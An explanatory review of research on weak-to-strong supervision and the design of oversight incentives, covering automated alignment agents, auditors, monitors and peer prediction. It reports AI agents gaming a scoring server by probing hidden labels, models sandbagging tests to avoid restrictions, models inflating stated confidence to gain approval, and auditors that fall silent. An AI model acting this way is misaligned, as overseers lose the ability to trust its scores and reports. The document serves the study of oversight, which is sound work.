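A method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) suggests that unlabelled data can be more useful in practice. The student learns during training how much weight to give each of several weak models, and it usually gives the most to the most accurate one, although it has no information about their accuracy. This is consistent with the two-world example, which shows only that there is no guarantee. Finding the most accurate supervisor also solves only part of the problem, because it may not be the most useful one.

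### Nine AI agents work on the problem

The largest reported gain came from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) summarises the experiment, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it in full in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers, which is close to the task that had the worst results in 2023.

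Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start. They shared findings and code with one another. After five days, 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. Without separate starting suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' score.

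Some of the methods relied heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One method (PGR 0.93) searched the student's internal activations, without using labels, for a direction that separated better answers from worse ones. It used the weak labels mainly to determine which end of that direction meant "better" and which examples to trust. It then adjusted the student to prefer the same answer regardless of the order in which the two appeared. Another method (PGR 0.78) estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong and trained the student on corrected labels.

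The team then applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, twice the researchers' result on code. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the untrained student's predictions were less reliable.

The team also tried the method that corrects labels on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they measured those preferences too simply, by asking only for an immediate choice between A and B.

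The agents also gamed the score. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Agents changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. They also trained with many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, but according to Anthropic, the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

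Even for the honest entries, the agents improved their methods by checking them against ground truth hundreds of hours into the search. A developer facing the real problem would have no ground truth to check against. The comparison with the two researchers is also uneven, because the agents did far more work. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents had found the methods on a different task, although the team still tuned the settings for the new tasks. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied such agents to ten alignment failures and report significant reductions, again on problems that public benchmarks can score.

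### Choosing which labels to use

In *Trust Functions*, a small network learns when the supervisor is likely to be right. Its input is the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer, which may contain signs of an error that don't show in the answer itself. The researchers train it on questions with known answers, use it to score the supervisor's labels on new questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring labels.

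Training on labels chosen by this filter raised the score of the student in the earlier example from 73.8% to 80.9%. Weak labels chosen at random raised it to 74.7%, and correct labels raised it to 81.2%. Across eight combinations of supervisor and student, the filtered labels did significantly better than correct labels in one and were statistically indistinguishable from them in five. The filter mattered less on competition mathematics, where one student rose from 18.9% to 26.6% with filtered labels and to 26.0% with unfiltered ones. The network also worked less well when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

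In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer by itself. They use the model's own answers as labels for those questions and weak labels for the rest. This did better than competing methods on three benchmarks.

Another option is to have the supervisor criticize the student's answers instead of labeling them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on the student's answer, then had the student revise it. A critic doesn't need to know the answer to point out that a proof has skipped a case. On a test of following precise instructions, criticism from a model about a quarter of the student's size raised the score from 61.6% to 72.1%. On hard science questions, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Both gains were measured against the student's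 first answers, so part of the improvement may come from having a second try. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the researchers deliberately used bad criticism, reusing a comment that had made a correct answer wrong.

Jin and colleagues then trained the student to answer as if it had received the criticism. Its score on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Its score on the science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. But they kept a criticism for training only if the revised answer was correct, and they needed trusted answers to check that.

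Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, show how much the student's performance depends on what it copies. Their supervisor scored 51.3% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, while the student scored 56.7% before learning from it. Training the student to imitate the supervisor lowered its score to about 50%. When they instead rewarded the student for producing what reinforcement learning had made the supervisor more likely to write, its score rose to 63.1%. This method also relied on trusted answers at an earlier stage, because the supervisor's own training had used rewards that a program could verify.

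### Whether people are like weak models

All these experiments used weak models as supervisors. The results apply to human judges only if a student responds to people's errors much as it does to weak models' errors, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

Human errors may be easier to imitate than those of small models. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they have had a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including their misconceptions. Burns and colleagues' students had no such practice with small models' errors. To see what would happen if imitation were easy, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, because real judges make some random slips that no model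 can predict. But a model that can predict a judge's systematic errors is in a similar position to one that can read the judge's opinion. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors is little reassurance about human judges, since it concerns the errors of small models.

Pretraining may also have made the tests too easy. The pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the language tasks, along with good human answers, so the weak labels only had to draw out what the student had already seen. For the largest students, a prompt with five correct examples often worked about as well as training, which suggests the knowledge was easy to reach. The forum post concludes that the method's ceiling is roughly the best human performance in the pretraining data. Even with that ceiling, the method could help a judge who knows less than the experts, such as a shop assistant rating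 legal advice. It would help much less where the model has learned something that no person has written down.

Burns and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student used DINO, which had learned from images without labels. Trained on AlexNet's labels, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. A smaller version of the student had a PGR of 0.58. A student can therefore do better than its supervisor without having seen the right answers in pretraining. But people can easily recognise most of what is in these pictures, so the experiment does not test knowledge beyond theirs.

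A student may also benefit from copying the judge. In the 2023 experiments, the labels were fixed before training and the researchers did not use the resulting reward models to train a chatbot, so they left out judge hacking, where an accurate picture of the judge's mistakes helps the student. The forum post compares this to pupils who learn to "guess the teacher's password". Jin and colleagues cite a study in which strong models satisfied their weak supervisors on prompts the supervisors understood but remained misaligned on others. A high PGR on questions the supervisor can judge would not reveal this misalignment.

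The most direct way to test the analogy is to use people as the supervisors. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) did this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, after experiments with weak models as supervisors. In the weak-model experiments, students trained on a weak model's example answers did better than the weak model but worse than students trained on correct examples. The researchers then trained the students on the weak model's choices between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such choices without a separate reward model. This added little or nothing, and sometimes made the students worse.

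The researchers attribute this to the penalty DPO needs to keep the student close to its starting point. When the penalty was weak, the student learned to exploit errors in the judge's choices, and when it was strong, the student could not change enough to unlearn the mistakes in the example answers. On mathematics problems, DPO did improve the student when the judge always chose correctly.

The researchers got better results by using the same choices to revise the examples. The student writes an alternative to each example answer, which replaces the original if the judge prefers it. The researchers then train a new student on the revised set and repeat. The judge's choices now determine only which answers the student learns from, so the student can change a great deal without training directly on the judge's preferences.

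For the human version, the researchers recruited workers to write example answers to everyday requests and to choose between pairs of answers under time pressure. The student was a 70-billion-parameter model. Repairing the examples again improved the student and did better than DPO, so the result also held with human supervisors. However, these workers made mistakes because they were short of time, and people who lack the knowledge to judge an answer may make different ones. Burns and colleagues suggested a test closer to that situation, in which third-grade pupils would supervise the strongest models available.

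## Supervision as a mechanism design problem

The experiments so far took the judging arrangement as given and measured what a model learned from it. A developer can also change the arrangement by choosing who judges, what the judges see and what reward the model gets for each verdict. Mechanism design, the theory behind the Institute's formulation, is the study of how to choose such rules when the people they affect know things the rule-maker does not.

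Suppose a company has a spare parking space and wants it to go to the employee who values it most. Dana would pay £60 a month for it, Eli £45 and Farah £20, but the manager doesn't know these figures. If the manager asks how much they would like the space, all three will exaggerate, because there is no penalty for it. If the manager sells it to the highest bidder for the amount bid, all three will bid less than the space is worth to them, hoping for a bargain, and Dana may bid so low that she loses it.

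The manager can avoid both problems by taking sealed bids, giving the space to the highest bidder and charging them the second-highest bid. Dana bids £60 and pays £45. She would have paid the same if she had bid £50, and lost the space if she had bid £40. If Eli bid £70, he would win and pay £60 for something worth £45 to him. Whatever the others bid, no bidder can do better than to bid what the space is worth to them.

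In this example, the values are the employees' private information and the bids are their reports. The rules turn the reports into an outcome and a reward for each person. Dana's reward is the value of the space to her minus what she pays. A situation is an equilibrium when nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each party's best strategy.

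A designer looking for the best rules only has to consider those that make honesty each person's best choice. This follows from the revelation principle, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) traces to Gibbard in 1973 and Myerson in 1979. It states that any result a mechanism can achieve can also be achieved by one that asks people directly for their private information and gives them no reason to lie. Suppose that when winners pay their own bids, everyone does best by bidding two thirds of their value. The manager could instead ask for the values and enter two thirds of each as a bid in the same auction. If Dana reports her value of £60, the manager bids £40 for her. Lying wouldn't help her, because it would only change a bid that was already her best.

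### The parties to supervision

| Part | Parking space | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The manager | The developer |
| Private information | What the space is worth to each person | What the model knows about its output, what the judge really thinks of it |
| Reports | Bids | Answers, verdicts, stated confidence, advice |
| Rules | The highest bid wins | Who sees what, and how verdicts combine |
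| Rewards | The space, minus the payment | Scores in training, wages, permission to act |

The strong model has most of the private information. Its reward is a number in a training program, which the developer can raise for free. The human judges know what they really think and how sure they are, and the developer pays them money. Paying them per verdict gives them a reason to hurry, and paying them for agreeing with other judges gives them a reason to guess the majority view. Any AI helpers have private information about what they found in the output. If training rewarded them for satisfying judges, they may have learned to confirm what a judge already believes. The developer has to consider these incentives together, because a rule that makes the model honest helps little if it also makes the judges careless.

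*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposed a way to measure how well a set-up rewards honesty. A model argues for the true answer in one trial and the false answer in another, and the researchers record the probability the judge assigns to the answer the model argued for. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first trial and the false answer 0.6 in the second, the difference is about 0.29, which means the set-up rewards honesty somewhat more than dishonesty.

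The judge's accuracy can't replace the agent score difference. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it argued would be right just as often, but the agent score difference would be zero because lying would score as well as telling the truth. However, the measure depends on a model that lies on request, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie more convincingly.

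### Abilities that a model can hide but not fake

The employees in the parking example only report, whereas an AI agent also acts. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), supported by a grant from the Institute's Alignment Project, develops a general framework for such agents. In this framework, the developer doesn't know what a model can do, what it can find out or what it tends to pursue. The model first reports on these things, then receives instructions and a schedule of rewards, learns about its situation, and acts.

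Besides a statement, a report can be a test score, an interview, a record from a trial period or the model's behaviour in training, because a developer may use any of these to decide what the model is allowed to do next. Permissions fit the same framework, since forbidding an action is equivalent to giving it an infinitely negative reward.

The framework relies on the fact that a model can deliberately score below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but can't pass a test that is beyond it. Similarly, a chess master can lose to a beginner on purpose, but a beginner can't choose to beat a master. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

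This asymmetry changes the revelation principle. In the parking example, the designer has to make honesty better than every possible lie, because anyone can write any number on a bid. Here the designer has to deter only the lies a model can back up. However, the proof requires that if one model can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can pass for the third.

The designer also has to secure obedience, and can't do so separately from honesty. Suppose a model earns 5 if it shows its full ability and follows its instructions. It earns 3 if it shows its ability but disobeys, because close monitoring catches it, and 4 if it hides its ability but obeys. Either departure alone leaves it worse off, but doing both may earn it 8, because a model that hides its ability may get only light monitoring. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation, and their version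 of incentive compatibility rules it out as well.

The sandbagging example shows when tests of ability are useful. To put it in terms of money, suppose a model decides how much to spend on repairs. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The model can observe this amount but always wants to spend £250 more. The developer can't observe it and can only set a spending limit. If the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, the best limit is £750, which is £1,000 minus the model's £250 bias. This limit reduces the expected harm by a third compared with no limit.

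Suppose there are two kinds of model and the developer doesn't know which it has. If the more capable kind is less biased, the developer should give it the higher limit. It then gains nothing by hiding its ability, and the less capable kind can't pass the test. The developer does as well as if it knew which kind it had.

But suppose the more capable kind overspends by £400 and the other by £100. Their ideal limits are £600 and £900, so the more capable model can get an extra £300 by failing the test. The developer then does best to ignore the test and give both the same limit, about £710 if the two kinds are equally common. Bergemann and colleagues find that questions about bias are similarly useless in their setting, where any model can claim to be unbiased. These cases are deliberately simple, but they suggest that the value of capability tests depends on whether more capable models are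 also better aligned, which the tests don't measure.

### When permission depends on stated confidence

A model can inflate its stated confidence more easily than its test score. This matters because developers may let a model act alone when it says it is confident and require approval when it doesn't. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding a model for acting alone can make its confidence reports unreliable.

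Suppose a coding model states the chance that its change will work. The developer compares this number with the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and deducts the square of the difference from the reward. On average the deduction is smallest when the model states the true chance, so honesty is best. Now the developer approves any change with a stated chance of at least 90%, and approval is worth v to the model. If the true chance is p, claiming 90% costs an extra (0.9 − p)² on average, so the model does better to exaggerate whenever

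v > (0.9 − p)²

For a change with a 70% chance of success, the right-hand side is only 0.04.

A model faces a trilemma if some of its most useful actions fall below the confidence threshold for acting without approval. It can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without approval. It can do any two of these, but must give up the third by choosing an easier version of the task that it is confident about, exaggerating its confidence, or asking for permission.

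A developer who expects exaggeration can allow for it by raising the approval threshold. Suppose v is 0.04 and the developer wants to approve changes with at least a 70% chance of success. The developer can set the threshold at 90%. Models with a true chance between 70% and 90% will then claim exactly 90%, while those below 70% would lose more by claiming 90% than they would gain from approval. The developer approves the right changes even though many of the reports are false. This works only while v is at most (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Above that, some models with a chance below 70% would claim even 100% to get approval.

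Lovén and colleagues tested the effect by selecting answers instead of training a model. A small open model wrote 32 answers to each of 100 questions, and a program chose the answer with the highest reward. With no bonus for clearing the threshold, this halved the average squared gap between confidence and correctness compared with taking a single answer. A large bonus made the gap 41% wider than it was without one. Confidence was the average probability the model assigned to its own words, and the program knew the correct answers. The experiment therefore confirms what this reward selects for, but doesn't show that a model would learn to exaggerate in training.

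Both proposed solutions are hard to arrange when the model knows more than its supervisors. The model could pass doubtful tasks to someone competent, under rules that the developer enforces, but there may be nobody more competent. Alternatively, a separate critic that gains nothing from approval could report the chance of success, but it would need to know that chance as well as the model does, and a weaker assistant usually won't.

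### Voters and better-informed representatives

UK AISI regards representative democracy as a special case of weak-to-strong alignment. Voters choose officials who know more about policy than they do, and can influence them in two ways. They can replace officials whose goals seem to differ from theirs (selection), and the threat of losing office can make officials behave well whatever their goals (sanction). Both depend on what voters can see, so an official may do better by choosing the policy voters believe is right, even when another policy is better.

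Snyder (2011) describes research on this problem by Kenneth Shotts, a political economist at Stanford. In a 2001 paper, Shotts and two co-authors defined pandering as an official carrying out the policy that voters think is best for them, while knowing that another is better. For example, Governor Earl Warren of California, who faced a difficult election in 1950, proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear they were not communists, seven months after he denounced a similar oath for university staff. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

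A small example shows when pandering pays. Voters think plan A is right with probability 0.7, but the mayor knows that plan B is right this time. If the results come out before the election, voters re-elect a mayor who chose correctly. Otherwise they re-elect a mayor who chose A. Let q be the chance that the results come out in time. Then

- choosing B leads to re-election with probability q
- choosing A leads to re-election with probability 1 − q

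A mayor who cares only about re-election therefore chooses B only if q is more than one half. The voters' 70% confidence in A makes it the popular plan but doesn't affect this threshold, which would be the same if they were 51% or 99% sure. When q is below one half, even a mayor who always knows the right plan chooses A every time and is right 70% of the time, as often as the voters would have been on their own.

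Voters can have good reason to reward officials who agree with them. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) considers officials who may not share the voters' goals. Suppose option A is right for the voters with probability 0.7 and option B is right otherwise. Suppose also that 60% of officials share the voters' goals, the rest want the opposite, and all of them follow their own preferences. By Bayes' rule, a mayor who chooses A shares the voters' goals with probability 0.78, and one who chooses B with probability 0.39. Voters who know nothing else should replace the mayor who chose B, even though B is sometimes right, because a new mayor would share their goals with probability 0.6.

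In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials also value making their preferred choice. If re-election is worth d times as much to them as that choice, every official may pander when

d(1 − 2q) > 1

With d at 5, this means q is below 40%, and the limit approaches 50% as d grows. There is also a better equilibrium, in which voters re-elect the mayor whenever the results stay unknown. The mayor then gains nothing from popularity and risks losing office only if caught making a wrong choice. All officials choose the right plan if dq > 1, so with d at 5, q must be above 20%. When q is between 20% and 40%, either equilibrium is possible. How judges treat outputs that nobody can check may therefore matter as much as how many outputs they check.

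Errors in the checks make pandering more attractive. If a fifth of published results were wrong in the mayor's example, the mayor would choose B only if q exceeded 62.5%. Snyder reports that in a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, unbiased but fallible media coverage sometimes increases pandering, because an official may fear being wrongly criticized for a good but unpopular choice.

An official who behaves well under threat of sanction also reveals little about their goals. In Maskin and Tirole's better equilibrium, officials with opposite goals make the same choices in their first term. In their second, with no election ahead, they act on their own goals. Similarly, a model with bad goals could behave well wherever its developer can check it, and its record would then be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

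### Where elections and training differ

An official normally serves for years between elections. Maskin and Tirole weigh the drawbacks of replacing officials against the risk of keeping a bad one, and that risk favours shorter terms. A model in training has no such term, because it can receive a reward for every output. The closest equivalent is the time a model spends in use between updates, when mistaken judgements no longer change it but there may also be nobody correcting it.

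Elections also have rival candidates, whose promises can be informative. Suppose candidates must keep their promises and promise only the plan they prefer. If 60% of a large group of candidates share the voters' goals, about 60% will promise the right plan, so voters can identify it as the most common promise. If candidates will promise anything to win, promises just lead to more pandering. Sampling a hundred answers from one model is a poor substitute for a hundred candidates, because the answers come from the same training and may share a bias.

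The biggest difference is that a training update changes the model itself, whereas an election replaces the official. A model can therefore learn to pander without ambition or foresight. When the judges wrongly believe A, answering A earns approval with probability 1 − q and answering B with probability q. Training strengthens whichever answer earns more, so the threshold for q is again one half. A mayor can stop pandering after the last election, but a model that has learned to repeat its judges' beliefs may continue when nobody is judging.

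Maskin and Tirole find that unelected officials do better than elected ones when the public knows little, feedback is slow and the right answer is hard to find. An elected official has less reason to investigate, since pandering requires only knowing public opinion. Similarly, the arithmetic model stopped doing the arithmetic when any answer containing "python" earned full marks.

Weak-to-strong alignment often involves the same conditions, but they don't by themselves justify trusting the model instead of training it on weak verdicts. An unaccountable official is right only as often as their goals match the voters', so if 60% of officials share the voters' goals and voters are right 70% of the time, voters should decide for themselves. A developer would need good evidence of a model's goals before trusting it, and ordinary verdicts on its output may not provide any.

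### Whether the framing fits

Mechanism design predicts behaviour by assuming that each party acts on preferences. Bergemann and colleagues offer several interpretations of a trained model's preferences, which could be whatever training reinforced or just a compact description of consistent choices. They cite studies in which GPT models usually passed tests of consistent choice and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. They also argue that competition will push AI agents towards consistency, because others can exploit an agent whose choices contradict each other. However, measured preferences can change with the prompt, so a mechanism that works under one set of instructions may fail under another.

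Incentives can shape a model's behavior even if the model doesn't understand them. If developers retrain models whenever they catch misconduct, the misconduct that remains will tend to be the kind they don't catch. But training may also miss a strategy that would earn more reward. Lyu and colleagues' model, for instance, exploited its judge's flaws only after the researchers had planted the tricks. In the confidence example, raising a report from 70% to 71% doesn't increase the reward, so a model that changes its reports in small steps might never reach 90%, which does. An equilibrium describes where training would settle if it explored every option, but a finite training run may stop elsewhere. For the same reason, a model may not find an honest strategy even when a good mechanism rewards it most.

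The theory also assumes that the developer can choose rewards freely. In one respect this is easier with a model than with people, because a reward of a million is as easy to give as a reward of one. But Bergemann and colleagues point out that a reward can depend only on what someone can measure. If the developer can observe both the action and the situation exactly, it can reward the right action in every case, but if it observes neither, rewards are useless. A judge who can see which software patch a model chose, but not which flaw the software has, must give each patch the same reward whatever the flaw, so the reward can't depend on whether the patch fixes the flaw. Better measurement may therefore help more than a better-designed reward.

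Rules work only if the developer keeps to them. In the spending example, the shared limit of £710 removes the reason to fail the test. But if a model shows that it is the more capable and more biased kind, the developer will want to cut its limit to £600. A model that has learned to expect this once again has a reason to fail. Developers often revise their models and policies, and Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out such revisions because it assumes the designer sets the rules once.

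The assumption that incentives can improve the judges is the hardest to defend. Many of the human errors that UK AISI lists are involuntary. Better pay may make judges more attentive, but it won't help a judge who believes something false or can't follow the code. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned more for correct verdicts, but that wasn't enough to keep them from making more mistakes on programs from the trained model. The study didn't vary the pay, so it can't show how much the bonus helped.

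This limits what payments to judges can achieve, but a mechanism also determines what judges see, which cases they handle and how much each verdict counts. A judge who can't find a bug may still know that they are guessing, and a developer can give a guessed verdict less weight without changing the judge.

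## Three mechanisms: a weak monitor, random review and peer prediction

A judge who can't tell good output from bad may still be able to answer an easier question, such as what the model is trying to achieve, which outputs look suspicious, or what other models are likely to say. Researchers have designed mechanisms around each of these questions.

### A monitor that sees the model's bias

Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that can't do the model's task but can see how the model is biased, perhaps by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. Take the model that decides how much to spend on repairs. The right amount is again equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, and only the model can observe it. The model prefers to spend b more than the right amount. The monitor has its own bias and prefers to spend w more. People want exactly the right amount, and they decide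 how much power to give the monitor:

- With approval, the monitor either lets the model spend what it likes or fixes spending at £500, the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the repairs.
- With a permitted range, the monitor sets a floor or a ceiling, and the model chooses any amount within it.
- With a reward schedule, the monitor attaches a reward or a charge to each amount, and the model weighs this against its own preference.

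People's loss is the average squared distance between the amount spent and the right amount, in thousands of pounds. Writing d for b − w, the losses are

- approval: b² if the monitor approves, 1/12 if it refuses
- permitted range: d² − (4/3)|d|³ + 2wd(1 − 2|d|) + w²
- reward schedule: w²

The monitor approves if d² is at most 1/12 + w². The formula for the permitted range applies when d is between −1/2 and 1/2. If the biases differ by more than 1/2, the monitor allows only one amount, and the loss is 1/12 + w².

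The reward schedule has the simplest formula because the monitor can use it to replace the model's bias with its own. It charges the model 2d for every unit spent. If θ is the right amount and a is the amount spent, the model maximises

−(a − θ − b)² − 2da

which is highest at a = θ + w. The monitor gets exactly the overspending it prefers without ever learning the right amount.

Now suppose the monitor's bias is £100. The model has a bias of £300 with probability p and no bias otherwise. A monitor with approval power lets both kinds of model act, because a fixed £500 would be worse by the monitor's standard. A monitor that can set a range gives the biased model a ceiling of £900 and the unbiased model a floor of £200. People would never want that floor, but the monitor sets it because the unbiased model spends too little by the monitor's standard.

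| Monitor's power | Loss, unbiased model | Loss, biased model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.09p |
| Permitted range | 0.0027 | 0.0633 | 0.0027 + 0.0607p |
| Reward schedule | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |

Approval is best for people when p is below about 9%, the permitted range is best from there to about 12%, and the reward schedule is best above that. A more powerful monitor corrects a biased model better but interferes more with an unbiased one. The order of the best mechanisms reverses as the monitor's own bias grows. With p fixed at 5%, the reward schedule is best while the monitor's bias is below about £58, the permitted range is best from there to about £83, and approval is best above that.

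People can do better still by restricting which reward schedules the monitor may choose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu with one schedule for each bias the model might have, so the monitor reports a bias by choosing a schedule. Each schedule cancels the reported bias for amounts between £0 and £1,000. It forbids all other amounts except two absurd ones, which in this example could be £1,600 and minus £600 (taking money out of the repair fund). The rewards for these two amounts are just high enough that a model would choose one of them if its preferred spending still fell outside the normal range.

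If the monitor reports the true bias, the model has no bias left and spends the right amount. Suppose the true bias is £300 and the monitor reports £200, to leave the £100 of overspending that it prefers. This works while the right amount is below £900. Above that, the model's preferred amount is more than £1,000, so it spends £1,600. The monitor's average loss is 0.03 if it reports £200 and 0.01 if it reports £300, so it tells the truth. A monitor that preferred underspending would have a reason to overstate the bias, but the risk of the model choosing minus £600 would deter it in the same way.

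To build this menu, people need only an upper limit on the monitor's bias, which determines how extreme the absurd amounts must be. The monitor, however, needs an exact value for the model's bias. Even an honest monitor that read the bias £10 too low would lead the model to choose £1,600 whenever the right amount was above £990, which would be 1% of the time. In a setting where mistakes do more harm, the developer would have to make a disastrous action attractive to the model and rely on the monitor never to make a mistake.

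The monitor also needs evidence of the model's motives that the model can't easily disguise. The model's written reasoning may not meet this requirement, because training can change what a model writes for its overseers, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### Reviewing answers that nobody flagged

Sometimes a developer has a judge who can recognise good answers but doesn't have time to check them all. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, propose having a cheaper model, the auditor, read every answer and flag any that appear wrong. The judge then reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. The judge could be a person, a debate between models or another trusted procedure. The random choice comes after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither model has access to it.

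Without the random reviews, the judge would see only flagged answers. An auditor that never flagged anything would then never be caught missing an error, and the model would appear to make no errors.

An auditor that starts out doing its job well can still lose its incentive to check. Agarwal and colleagues show this in a simpler game, where the auditor decides whether to check an answer and a check always reveals the truth. Suppose the model gains 1 point for a persuasive wrong answer and loses 4 if it is caught. The auditor loses 1 point for each check, gains 5 for a catch and loses 3 for a false alarm. If the model were always honest, the auditor would only lose points by checking, so it would stop. The model would then do better to cheat, and the auditor would do better to start checking again.

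The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the auditor checks a quarter of the answers and the model is honest half the time. The model's expected penalty for cheating, 4 × 1/4, then equals its gain of 1, and the auditor's expected gain from a check is 5/2 − 3/2 − 1, or zero. Doubling the model's penalty to 8 would halve the checking rate, but the model would still be honest only half the time, because how often it is honest depends on the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues add that training generally does not converge to this mixture, so behaviour may keep shifting. They therefore recommend changing the rewards during training.

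In the coding experiment, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model played programmer and auditor. The auditor could either write a test that it expected the program to fail or stay silent. In one run with fixed rewards, it earned 1 for exposing a real bug, could lose 1 for a false alarm, and lost nothing for staying silent about a faulty program. Partway through training, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time.

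When an algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards during training, the share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, while under fixed rewards it was about 60%. Much of this improvement came from the programmer declining to answer when it was likely to fail. On a separate benchmark, this programmer solved fewer problems than one trained with simple fixed rewards. Each condition had only one training run.

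These runs used tests with known answers to see which programs worked. They did not use a judge or random reviews, so the experiment shows the problem but does not test the proposed solution.

Random reviews make silence risky, because a review can expose an error that the auditor didn't flag, and the developer can then penalise both models. They also let the developer estimate how many errors the auditor misses. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge rejects 60 of them. The judge also reviews a random 10% of the other 900 and rejects 9 of those 90. Each of the 9 stands for 10 answers, so the estimate is 90 missed errors and 150 errors in total. Without the random reviews, the developer would know only about the first 60. Because unflagged answers can be wrong, the developer shouldn't record an unreviewed answer as correct.

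Agarwal and colleagues also derive a condition for honest work to pay. If the model can choose whether its answer is right or wrong, it does better to be right when

R × (q₁h − q₂f) > g

R is the penalty when the judge rejects an answer, and g is what the model gains from a persuasive wrong answer. The judge reviews a wrong answer with probability q₁ and a right one with probability q₂. The judge rejects a reviewed answer with probability h if it is wrong and f if it is right.

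Suppose the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers it reviews and 20% of the right ones, and reviews 10% of unflagged answers. If the auditor never flags anything, the bracket equals 0.06, so the penalty has to be about 17 times the gain. If the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the bracket rises to about 0.47, and a penalty just over twice the gain is enough. But if the auditor flags half the right answers and none of the wrong ones, the bracket is −0.03, and a larger penalty makes honesty less attractive.

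The condition treats these rates as fixed, although training will change them. Agarwal and colleagues do not work out the equilibrium of the full protocol, in which both models adapt.

The protocol can protect against a lazy or dishonest auditor, but it also depends on the judge being able to recognise a wrong answer. Ben, the judge who misses bugs in tidy code, would accept a tidy faulty program whether it reached him through a flag or a random review. The rewards and the estimated error rate are both based on the judge's verdicts, so his mistakes would affect both.

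### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for situations such as online reviews, where a site's operator wants people's real opinions but can compare them only with other people's.

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other doesn't work. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good, and a buyer has a pleasant experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. After an unpleasant experience, a buyer should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a pleasant one. If reviewers were paid for agreement, this buyer would earn more on average by falsely reporting a pleasant experience.

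The site can instead use each report to forecast the next buyer's report, and pay according to the forecast's accuracy. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next buyer actually reports. If the buyer honestly reports an unpleasant experience, the forecast gives a 54% chance that the next report will be pleasant. If the buyer lies, the forecast gives 71%. The buyer believes the figure is 54%, so honesty has the higher expected score, at −0.69 compared with −0.75. (The site can add a constant to make the payments positive.)

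Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the site knows what share of products are good and how often good and bad products please their buyers, and that the buyers start with the same beliefs, which is called a common prior.

With the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, the site no longer needs to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The score for the answer is

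ln(actual share of the answer / predicted share)

and people earn more if their predictions are accurate. If 40% of people give an answer and everyone predicted 25%, it scores 0.47. The answer that the other 60% gave, when everyone predicted 75%, scores −0.22. A minority answer can therefore pay more than the majority's. Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. In large groups, honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, though everyone still has to start from the same prior.

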